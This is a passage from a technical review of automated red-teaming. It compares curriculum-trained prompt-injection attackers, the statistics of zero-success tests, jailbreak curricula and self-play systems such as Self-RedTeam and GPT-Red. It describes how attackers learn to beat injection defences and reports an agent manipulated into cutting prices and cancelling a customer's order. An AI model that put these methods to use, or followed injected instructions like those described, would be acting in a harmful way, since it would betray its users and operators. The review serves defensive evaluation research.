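Yin and colleagues print one injection from each attacker, all for the same case, and these examples suggest a reason. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini openly tried to override the user's request, a kind of conflict that robust models learn to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano wrote an injection that did not conflict with the user's task, and the later attackers developed this approach. One example per attacker is weak evidence, but it fits Wen and colleagues' finding that an attacker can overfit to an easy model. A useful intermediate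 target has to resist the attacks that the final target also resists, so that the attacker has to learn different ones.

Measurements taken before the Terra stage show how little success an attacker needs to benefit from further training. Yin and colleagues gave two frozen attackers ten attempts at each GitHub case, or 1,800 attempts in all. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano never succeeded. The one later trained on Luna as well succeeded on 1.9% of attempts, with an ASR@10 of 6.1%. After training on Terra, it reached 45.0%.

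Even 1.9% overstates how good the second attacker's position was, because all of the roughly 34 successes fell on 11 of the 180 cases. If every case had a 1.9% success rate, about 14% of groups of eight would be informative. But the attacker succeeded about 31% of the time on those 11 cases, so nearly all groups on them would be informative and almost none on the rest, or about 6% overall. PISmith could evidently build on even this small share of informative groups.

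The other attacker's stage on Terra was not quite a complete failure. Yin and colleagues say the attacker had no initial learning signal, but afterwards it succeeded on 0.9% of attempts in the full test, or about 50 successes across about nine cases. About 22 of those were on the GitHub cases, where it previously had none in the same number of attempts. It may have found a successful attack by chance late in training, or PISmith's entropy bonus may have shifted it toward more promising attacks. Either way, an attacker may still learn something from a target that fails the test before a stage.

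The 45.0% includes the GitHub cases the attacker trained on. Its ASR@10 against Terra was about 39% on the other two settings combined, so most of what it learned carried over to them. Terra's reasoning effort made little difference to ASR@10, which was 48.4% at low effort and 43.6% at high effort.

Yin and colleagues report one result for each training sequence, and earlier work found that repeated runs can produce very different results. The gaps between 1.4% and 87.5% and between 1.6% and 45.0% are probably too large to be due to chance, but repeating the experiment would help show how reliable the sequence is. All the sequences also started with the same small attacker, and a more capable one might not need the same steps.

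### What zero successes in 1,800 attempts means

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the chance of no successes in 1,800 attempts is (1 − s)^1800, which falls to 5% when s is about 0.17%. At 95% confidence, the attacker's true success rate could therefore be from zero to about 0.17%, or one in 600. At that upper limit, about 1.3% of groups of eight would be informative, which might be enough to start learning in a long training run.

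A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026) recommends in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that developers publish such limits instead of only reporting that they saw no failures. For example, a test with 520 prompts and no harmful answers is consistent with a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%.

But Yin and colleagues' attempts were not independent. The attacker made ten attempts at each case, and some cases are much easier than others, so the result of one attempt gives some information about the other nine. Ten failures on a hopeless case are hardly more informative than one. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

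design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per case and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same case. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. It equals the full 1,800 attempts if ρ is 0, but only 180 if ρ is 1, meaning that each case always succeeds or always fails.

A run of pure failures gives no estimate of ρ because the outcomes don't vary. The results of the attacker that had also trained on Luna give a rough one. Even if its 34 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 11 cases, the variation between cases would be about three times what independent attempts would produce. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.22 and an effective sample of about 600. If the same correlation held for the first attacker, the upper limit on its success rate would rise from 0.17% to about 0.5%. At the extreme, with only 180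 effective attempts, the limit would be about 1.7%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size this way is an approximation, and here the correlation also comes from a different attacker.

The cases are also not independent. The 180 GitHub cases combine only 20 user tasks with nine planted tasks. If success depended entirely on the planted task, the test would amount to nine independent trials, and an attacker that failed all of them might still be able to succeed on up to 28% of similar planted tasks. The dependence is surely weaker than that, but more attempts at the same nine planted tasks would do little to narrow the uncertainty.

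All these limits apply to one frozen attacker. A tester usually wants to know whether the target would withstand an attacker trained against it, and that depends on how training runs turn out. Kaur argues that when each attempt builds on earlier ones, the whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. By that standard, one direct training run that ends at 0% is a sample of one, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a chance as high as 95% that another run would succeed.

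### Reusing the attacker on other models

Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker that had finished its training on Terra against six other targets, without further training. The second column of the table gives the ASR@10 of the Qwen model before any reinforcement learning. They also tested the trained attacker on Sol but did not report the untrained model's rate there.

| Target | Untrained attacker, ASR@10 | Trained attacker, single attempt | Trained attacker, ASR@10 |
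|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 0% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0.2% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | not reported | 2.9% | 7.3% |

The untrained attacker has nearly the same success rate against each of the first six targets, while the trained attacker's success rates range from 21.8% to 95.4%. AgentDyn's fixed attack text doesn't separate the targets much better than the untrained attacker does, since it succeeded only against the SecOPD model, in 3.6% of cases.

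The most striking example is DeepSeek's model. The untrained attacker failed in all 5,600 attempts against it, so by the rule of three that attacker's success rate should be below about 0.05%. The trained attacker succeeded 71.4% of the time. The 0.05% limit may be valid for the untrained attacker, but it doesn't apply to other attackers.

The attacks also worked outside AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, the Terra attacker's ASR@10 against Terra was 29.9%, ranging from 17.7% on workplace tasks to 91.4% on Slack messaging tasks. The untrained attacker scored zero on AgentDojo too.

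An attacker that has some success against a new model can be the starting point for a new curriculum. Yin and colleagues trained theirs further on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised its ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse-Spark-1.3, reporting better resistance to prompt injection. The attacker trained on version 1.2 still reached 73.9% against version 1.3, compared with 22.0% for the Terra attacker. A developer that tests each new version with an attacker trained on the previous one can therefore find weaknesses that an untrained attacker would miss.

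Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol, which costs considerably more to query than Terra, so the 7.3% comes from transfer alone. The Luna-trained attacker started its Terra stage at a similar level, with an ASR@10 of 6.1% on the GitHub cases. On those cases, the Terra attacker reaches 16.7% against Sol. A further training stage could well succeed, but nobody knows how much it would raise the rate. More attempts without training would add less. Going from five attempts to ten raised the rate by only 1.6 points, because the successes kept occurring on the same cases.

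### How much a zero is worth as evidence

Attacks on Terra succeeded 0% of the time under one training procedure and 45.0% under another, with the same starting attacker, learning algorithm and training cases. A tester who stopped after the first result would have missed Terra's vulnerability.

Kaur offers a way to weigh such a report. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure finds a failure in a model whose risk is too high, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in a model whose risk is acceptable. When the procedure finds nothing, the odds that the model is too risky change by a factor of

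(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single clean result divides those odds by nine. If q₁ is 0.1 and q₀ is zero, it multiplies them by 0.9, which hardly changes them. Direct training found nothing on Luna or Terra, though both were vulnerable, so its q₁ is probably low for models of this kind and an attacker of this size.

Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a model that testers already know to be vulnerable. Luna and Terra could now serve as positive controls. A tester whose method scores 0% on a new model could run it on Luna with the same budget. If it also scores 0% there, the first result is very weak evidence that the new model is robust. Yin and colleagues' hypothetical evaluator would have needed one more training run for this check.

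The same pattern appears outside reinforcement learning. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise its injection up to 64 times, the range rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The fixed injections also ranked the agents incorrectly. They succeeded less often against Kimi K2 (0.59%) than against Sonnet 5 (2.05%), but the revised injections succeeded on 95.41% of tasks for Kimi K2 and 30.66% for Sonnet 5.

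Some of that increase comes from having more tries, an effect that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns about in comparisons of success rates. But 64 independent attempts would raise Kimi's 0.59% to only about 31%, so revising the injections must have helped a great deal.

The success rate also depends on the attack's goal. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded 40.57% of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, but 7.90% of the time when they had to make the agent change something in an application.

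For the GPT-5.6 family, even the order of the models is uncertain. Yin and colleagues call Sol the most robust, followed by Terra and then Luna. OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, an attacker it trained, give the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's attacks through tools and outside content succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen these models, which probably lowered all three figures and may have narrowed the differences between them. The two sets of tests also used different scenarios. Luna's 2.94% is far below the 69.6% single-attempt rate that Yin and colleagues found, and it is not a general measure of how often injections work.

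### The same idea with chat refusals

All of Yin and colleagues' results concern prompt injection. In October 2026, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues tried a target curriculum on jailbreaks in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. Their targets were two open models, Gemma-4-31b-it and gpt-oss-120b, and the requests concerned weapons and illegal drugs. For each target, they made a series of versions that refuse progressively more often, ending with the original. These versions resemble the weakened copies that Guo and colleagues used in *Jailbreak-R1*, and making them also requires access to the target's weights.

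Burzyński and colleagues chose requests on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in thousands of attempts. They trained a separate attacker for each request, with four requests for each of three targets, two of which were Gemma with and without reasoning. Direct training had an average success rate of zero in 11 of the 12 settings. The curriculum had the highest average in all 12, although three of its averages were 1% or lower and the best was 61%. These averages are single-attempt success rates over three runs, and some runs never succeeded.

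The attacker advances to the next version of the target based only on whether its average score on the current version is high enough. When the gaps between versions were large, all three runs reached the original model and then failed there, much as the attacker trained on GPT-5-nano failed on Terra. Checking the attacker against the next version first, as Yin and colleagues do, would probably have exposed the problem. Smaller gaps solved it, but reducing them beyond a certain point brought no further gain.

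The curriculum lost its lead when one attacker trained on eight requests at once. The table shows average success on 39 requests not used in training. The propensity bound, an earlier method, samples replies from a weakened version of the target and adjusts the reward for how likely the original model would be to give them.

| Training method | Gemma-4-31b-it | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |
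| Target curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The propensity bound had barely worked on single requests, partly because the attacker often kept refusing to write attacks. With eight requests, it did best on both targets, and direct training on gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than the curriculum. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that a mixture of easier and harder requests can act as a curriculum by itself, since success on the easier ones teaches the attacker something it can use on the rest. A tester may therefore avoid a cold start by widening the range of tasks instead of looking for intermediate targets. A wider range would not have been enough for Yin and colleagues' GPT-5-nano attacker, which succeeded on none of the 180 cases when it first attacked Terra.

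The jailbreak results depend heavily on a strict automated judge. Burzyński and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the two targets. Other models agreed with its verdicts between 78% and 90% of the time, and tended to score gpt-oss-120b's own answers lower than it did. The success rates on that target may therefore be somewhat too high. But this can't easily explain why the curriculum so often succeeded where direct training found nothing, since both used the same judge.

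No other group appears to have repeated the full sequence of stages on newer commercial models. The results for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Spark-1.3 come from Yin and colleagues' own transfer tests, so they give a minimum for what a trained attacker can do against those models. An attacker trained directly on them might do much better, as happened with Muse-Spark-1.2.

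## Attackers and defenders trained together: Active Attacks, Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red

A target curriculum needs suitable intermediate models, which Yin and colleagues had to look for among existing ones. Another option is to train a single target to resist the attacker during the run, so that each version is harder to beat than the last. This also gives the developer a safer model, which is usually the main aim.

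How fast the target improves then affects how well the attacker learns. If the target improves too fast, almost every attempt fails and the reward is sparse again. If it improves too slowly, almost every attempt succeeds, and the attacker can keep repeating one attack. An attacker that succeeds 99% of the time also gets as few informative groups as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

### Taking away the reward for old attacks

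In *Active Attacks*, Yun and colleagues alternate between training the attacker and training the target. A GFlowNet attacker first trains against a fixed target, and the system saves the prompts that the judge scores as successful. The target then writes a refusal to each saved prompt and learns from these refusals by supervised fine-tuning. A new attacker then trains against the tuned target, and the cycle repeats.

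The attacker's reward for a prompt is the reference model's probability of writing it, multiplied by exp(score/β), where the score is the judge's estimate that the reply is harmful. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two kinds of prompt, which score 0.9 and 0.6. If β is 0.1, an ideal attacker writes the first kind about 20 times as often as the second. If safety tuning then lowers the first score to 0.05, the ideal attacker writes the second kind about 245 times as often as the first. Safety tuning removes most of the old attack's reward, whereas a novelty bonus has to compete with an attack that still works.

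Yun and colleagues call the result an easy-to-hard curriculum, because the attacker finds the easiest weaknesses first and the tuning removes them. But their attacker returns to its starting weights and loses its stored prompts after every round, whereas Yin and colleagues' attacker carried its skills from one target to the next. The reset keeps the attacker from going back to old attacks, but it also means that later rounds get harder without the attacker getting any better. Nothing in the procedure checks that the attacker can still succeed, and if the tuned target refused everything, the reset attacker would face a cold start.

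The variety of the attacks increased with each round and levelled off after five. Yun and colleagues conclude that a few rounds are enough, but their results don't rule out that the target had become too hard for a fresh attacker. The extra training added only 1 hour 18 minutes (5.76%) to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, because fine-tuning on refusals needs no new attacks or scoring.

### A wider range of attacks, and some mistakes

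Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker by tuning one copy of a target on each method's prompts, then attacking each copy with the other method's prompts. Both methods had the same number of queries. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy tuned on GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy tuned on Active Attacks prompts.

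The headline improvement Yun and colleagues report, more than 400-fold, is the ratio of 31.28% to 0.07%. A few more successes for the comparison method would shrink that ratio considerably, because 0.07% is only about two successes in three thousand attempts. On Llama-3.2-3B the corresponding rate was zero, so no ratio can be calculated. The 31.28% is also an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Still, Active Attacks had a much higher success rate on all four targets, averaging 28% compared with 0.24% for the other method.

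Its prompts succeeded 89% of the time against the original, untuned targets, compared with 97% for the GFlowNet's. On those rates alone, the GFlowNet looks better, but its attacks were much easier to defend against.

Some of the added variety may come from the judge's errors. Yun and colleagues list among their successful prompts an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which Llama Guard 2 classed as harmful specialist advice. As tuning removes the real successes, such errors are likely to make up more of what still earns reward. The misjudged prompts also enter the target's safety training and could teach it to refuse medical questions. The tuned model did about as well as the original on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none of them measures refusals of harmless questions.

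The tuned copies resisted at least 97% of the prompts from each of five other methods. This is only weak evidence that they would resist outside attackers, because all five methods used the same small attacker model and none appears to have trained against the finished copies.

### One model in both roles

A defender trained only to avoid harmful answers can always do well by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which that strategy loses points. Its system, Self-RedTeam, trains a single language model as attacker and defender at the same time.

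As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to make it less obvious, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious while staying harmless. As the defender, the model answers the rewritten request. It reasons before writing in both roles, but each role sees only the other's finished text. A safety classifier, WildGuard, then labels the prompt as harmful or harmless and the reply for both harmfulness and refusal.

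The defender gains a reward for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's score in this game is the negative of the defender's. If each reward is worth 1, the possible results are as follows.

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
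| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

When half the prompts are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point out of a possible 2. Without the second reward, it would earn the maximum. Penalizing refusals of harmless prompts also helps the attacker. If the defender starts refusing more prompts of both kinds, the attacker earns more from harmless prompts that trigger refusals, so it still has rewards to learn from when no harmful prompt succeeds.

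The attacker also gets one reward for following the required format and another for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Without the second reward, the attacker could turn every request into an attack, and the defender could again do well by refusing everything.

Self-RedTeam scales rewards across a whole batch, separately for each role, rather than comparing groups of attempts at the same task. With a simple pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of s, this gives each success an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), which is 1 when half the attempts succeed, about 5.7 at 3% and about 10 at 1%. Each attacker success therefore counts for more as the defender improves, much as it does under PISmith's multiplier, but the scaling can't help when a batch contains no successes. Liu and colleagues found that scaling each role separately was critical for training one model on opposing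 rewards.

### What the equilibrium argument proves

Self-RedTeam includes a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem assumes that an unsafe reply scores −1 and that any safe reply, including a refusal, scores at least 0.

At equilibrium, the defender must reply safely to every prompt. Suppose instead that its strategy gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could hold the defender's score to −1 by always sending that prompt, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

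This proof depends heavily on its assumptions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and that it covers only attackers that follow the rules on format and faithfulness. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, which may be wrong.

Another gap is that the proof treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt, while language models normally sample their replies. Suppose a defender answers a prompt well nine times in ten, scoring 0.5, and dangerously the tenth time, scoring −1. Its average is 0.35, so the attacker may have no reason to switch to that prompt, even though it sometimes works. The game's actual scoring can also break the theorem's assumption, because if the two rewards are equal, as in the table, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores the same as a refusal.

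### How much a changing attacker adds

Liu and colleagues report that attack success fell by up to 95% on models that already had ordinary safety training. That figure matches Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's result on plain harmful requests, where success fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Reductions were smaller on disguised requests, which are closer to what a trained attacker writes. The table gives success rates on two sets of disguised requests. "Fixed prompts" means the defender had the same kind of reinforcement learning but no attacker.

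| Model | Test | Original | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 26.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
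| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from training the defender, with or without self-play. Self-play adds a clear gain on WildJailbreak, but the training requests also came from that collection. On HarmBench, self-play helps two models slightly and makes no real difference to the others.

Self-play had a larger effect on the attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play. The attacker trained against the fixed defender also became less faithful to the original requests, so its high success rate overstated what it had found.

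The penalty for needless refusals did not always work by itself. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 98.4% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. After self-play without the private reasoning, it answered only 52.8%. With reasoning it answered 85.2%, and this rose to 93.6% when Liu and colleagues also trained the model on examples of its own ordinary, helpful answers. The version trained without reasoning had an attack success rate of 2.4% on WildJailbreak, against 21.4% for the full method, so anyone who compared only attack success would have chosen the less useful model.

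Liu and colleagues also tested three Qwen models against attack methods not used in training. On the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play cut the success rate of PAIR, which revises its prompts after each reply, from 21.8% to 10.8%, and that of AutoDAN from 17.0% to 10.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%, perhaps because the defender had trained only against single-turn attacks.

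### GPT-Red and its varied defenders

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play on a much larger scale, aimed mainly at prompt injection. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, alongside varied defender models, using about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. Each training scenario specifies which text the attacker controls, such as part of an email or a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.

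GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, while the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The task-completion condition serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's refusal penalty, since an agent that stops work at anything suspicious does not complete its task.

OpenAI says that stronger defenders force GPT-Red to find stronger and more diverse attacks, but gives little explanation of why the defenders need to vary. Variety may reduce overfitting. In earlier experiments, Wen and colleagues' attacker overfitted to a single easy model, which is harder to do when attacks have to work on many. If the defenders improve at different speeds, the attacker may also keep earning some reward from the weaker ones after the strongest have stopped failing.

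To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. However, these rates rise with the number of attempts, which OpenAI does not report for either side.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed an attack in a simulation, then used it on the real agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell, also for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This shows that GPT-Red's attacks can work on a deployed system it did not train against, though it developed this one on a close copy.

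### The effect on GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 therefore trained against an attacker that was no longer learning, and the self-play involved earlier defenders instead. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for every production model since GPT-5.3.

GPT-5.6-Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attack is in the user's own message. For attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, its failure rate is 3.77% according to TechRepublic, or about 75 times as high. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

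OpenAI's system card gives scores for known injections across several generations, where 1 means that every attack failed.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Search and function calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | 0.910 |

Most of the improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2, before OpenAI began using GPT-Red's forerunners, so something else must explain it. GPT-Red is a more plausible cause of the later gains on search and function calling. Sol's resistance to jailbreaks is about the same as GPT-5.5's, which also suggests that the training helped specifically with injections. But OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the size of the effect is unknown. The company tested for needless refusals and reports no loss of normal capabilities.

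OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, partly so that attackers can't use it, and has described it without publishing a technical paper or code. OpenAI hasn't said which learning algorithm it used, how many defenders it trained, how they differed, or how often it updated each side. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the training or tell which part of it mattered most.

### Which side gets ahead

By the end of Self-RedTeam's training, the defender's replies were harmless almost 100% of the time, so the attacker had few successes left to learn from. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had moved towards the safe equilibrium. But PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming still found weaknesses in the trained models, so the training attacker had probably stopped finding weaknesses before they were gone. GPT-Red, by contrast, could still break nearly every model it faced at the end of its training,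 including the defenders trained beside it. That is a good result for a testing tool, but it means the defenders had not caught up.

There is little evidence on how fast the attacker and target should each learn. Active Attacks tunes its target on a fixed schedule, whatever the attacker's success rate. Self-RedTeam updates both roles together and relies on scaling to give rare successes enough weight in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied how often AdvGRPO switches between attacker and target, but did not report how this affected the number of successful attacks. A developer could count the attacker's successes before each update to the target, as Yin and colleagues did between the stages of their curriculum, and delay the update if there were too few.

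Two months after GPT-5.6's release, Yin and colleagues ran the hardest outside test of robustness gained in this way. Their curriculum produced attackers that could beat Luna and Terra, two models in the GPT-5.6 family, even though the family's training had included GPT-Red's attacks.
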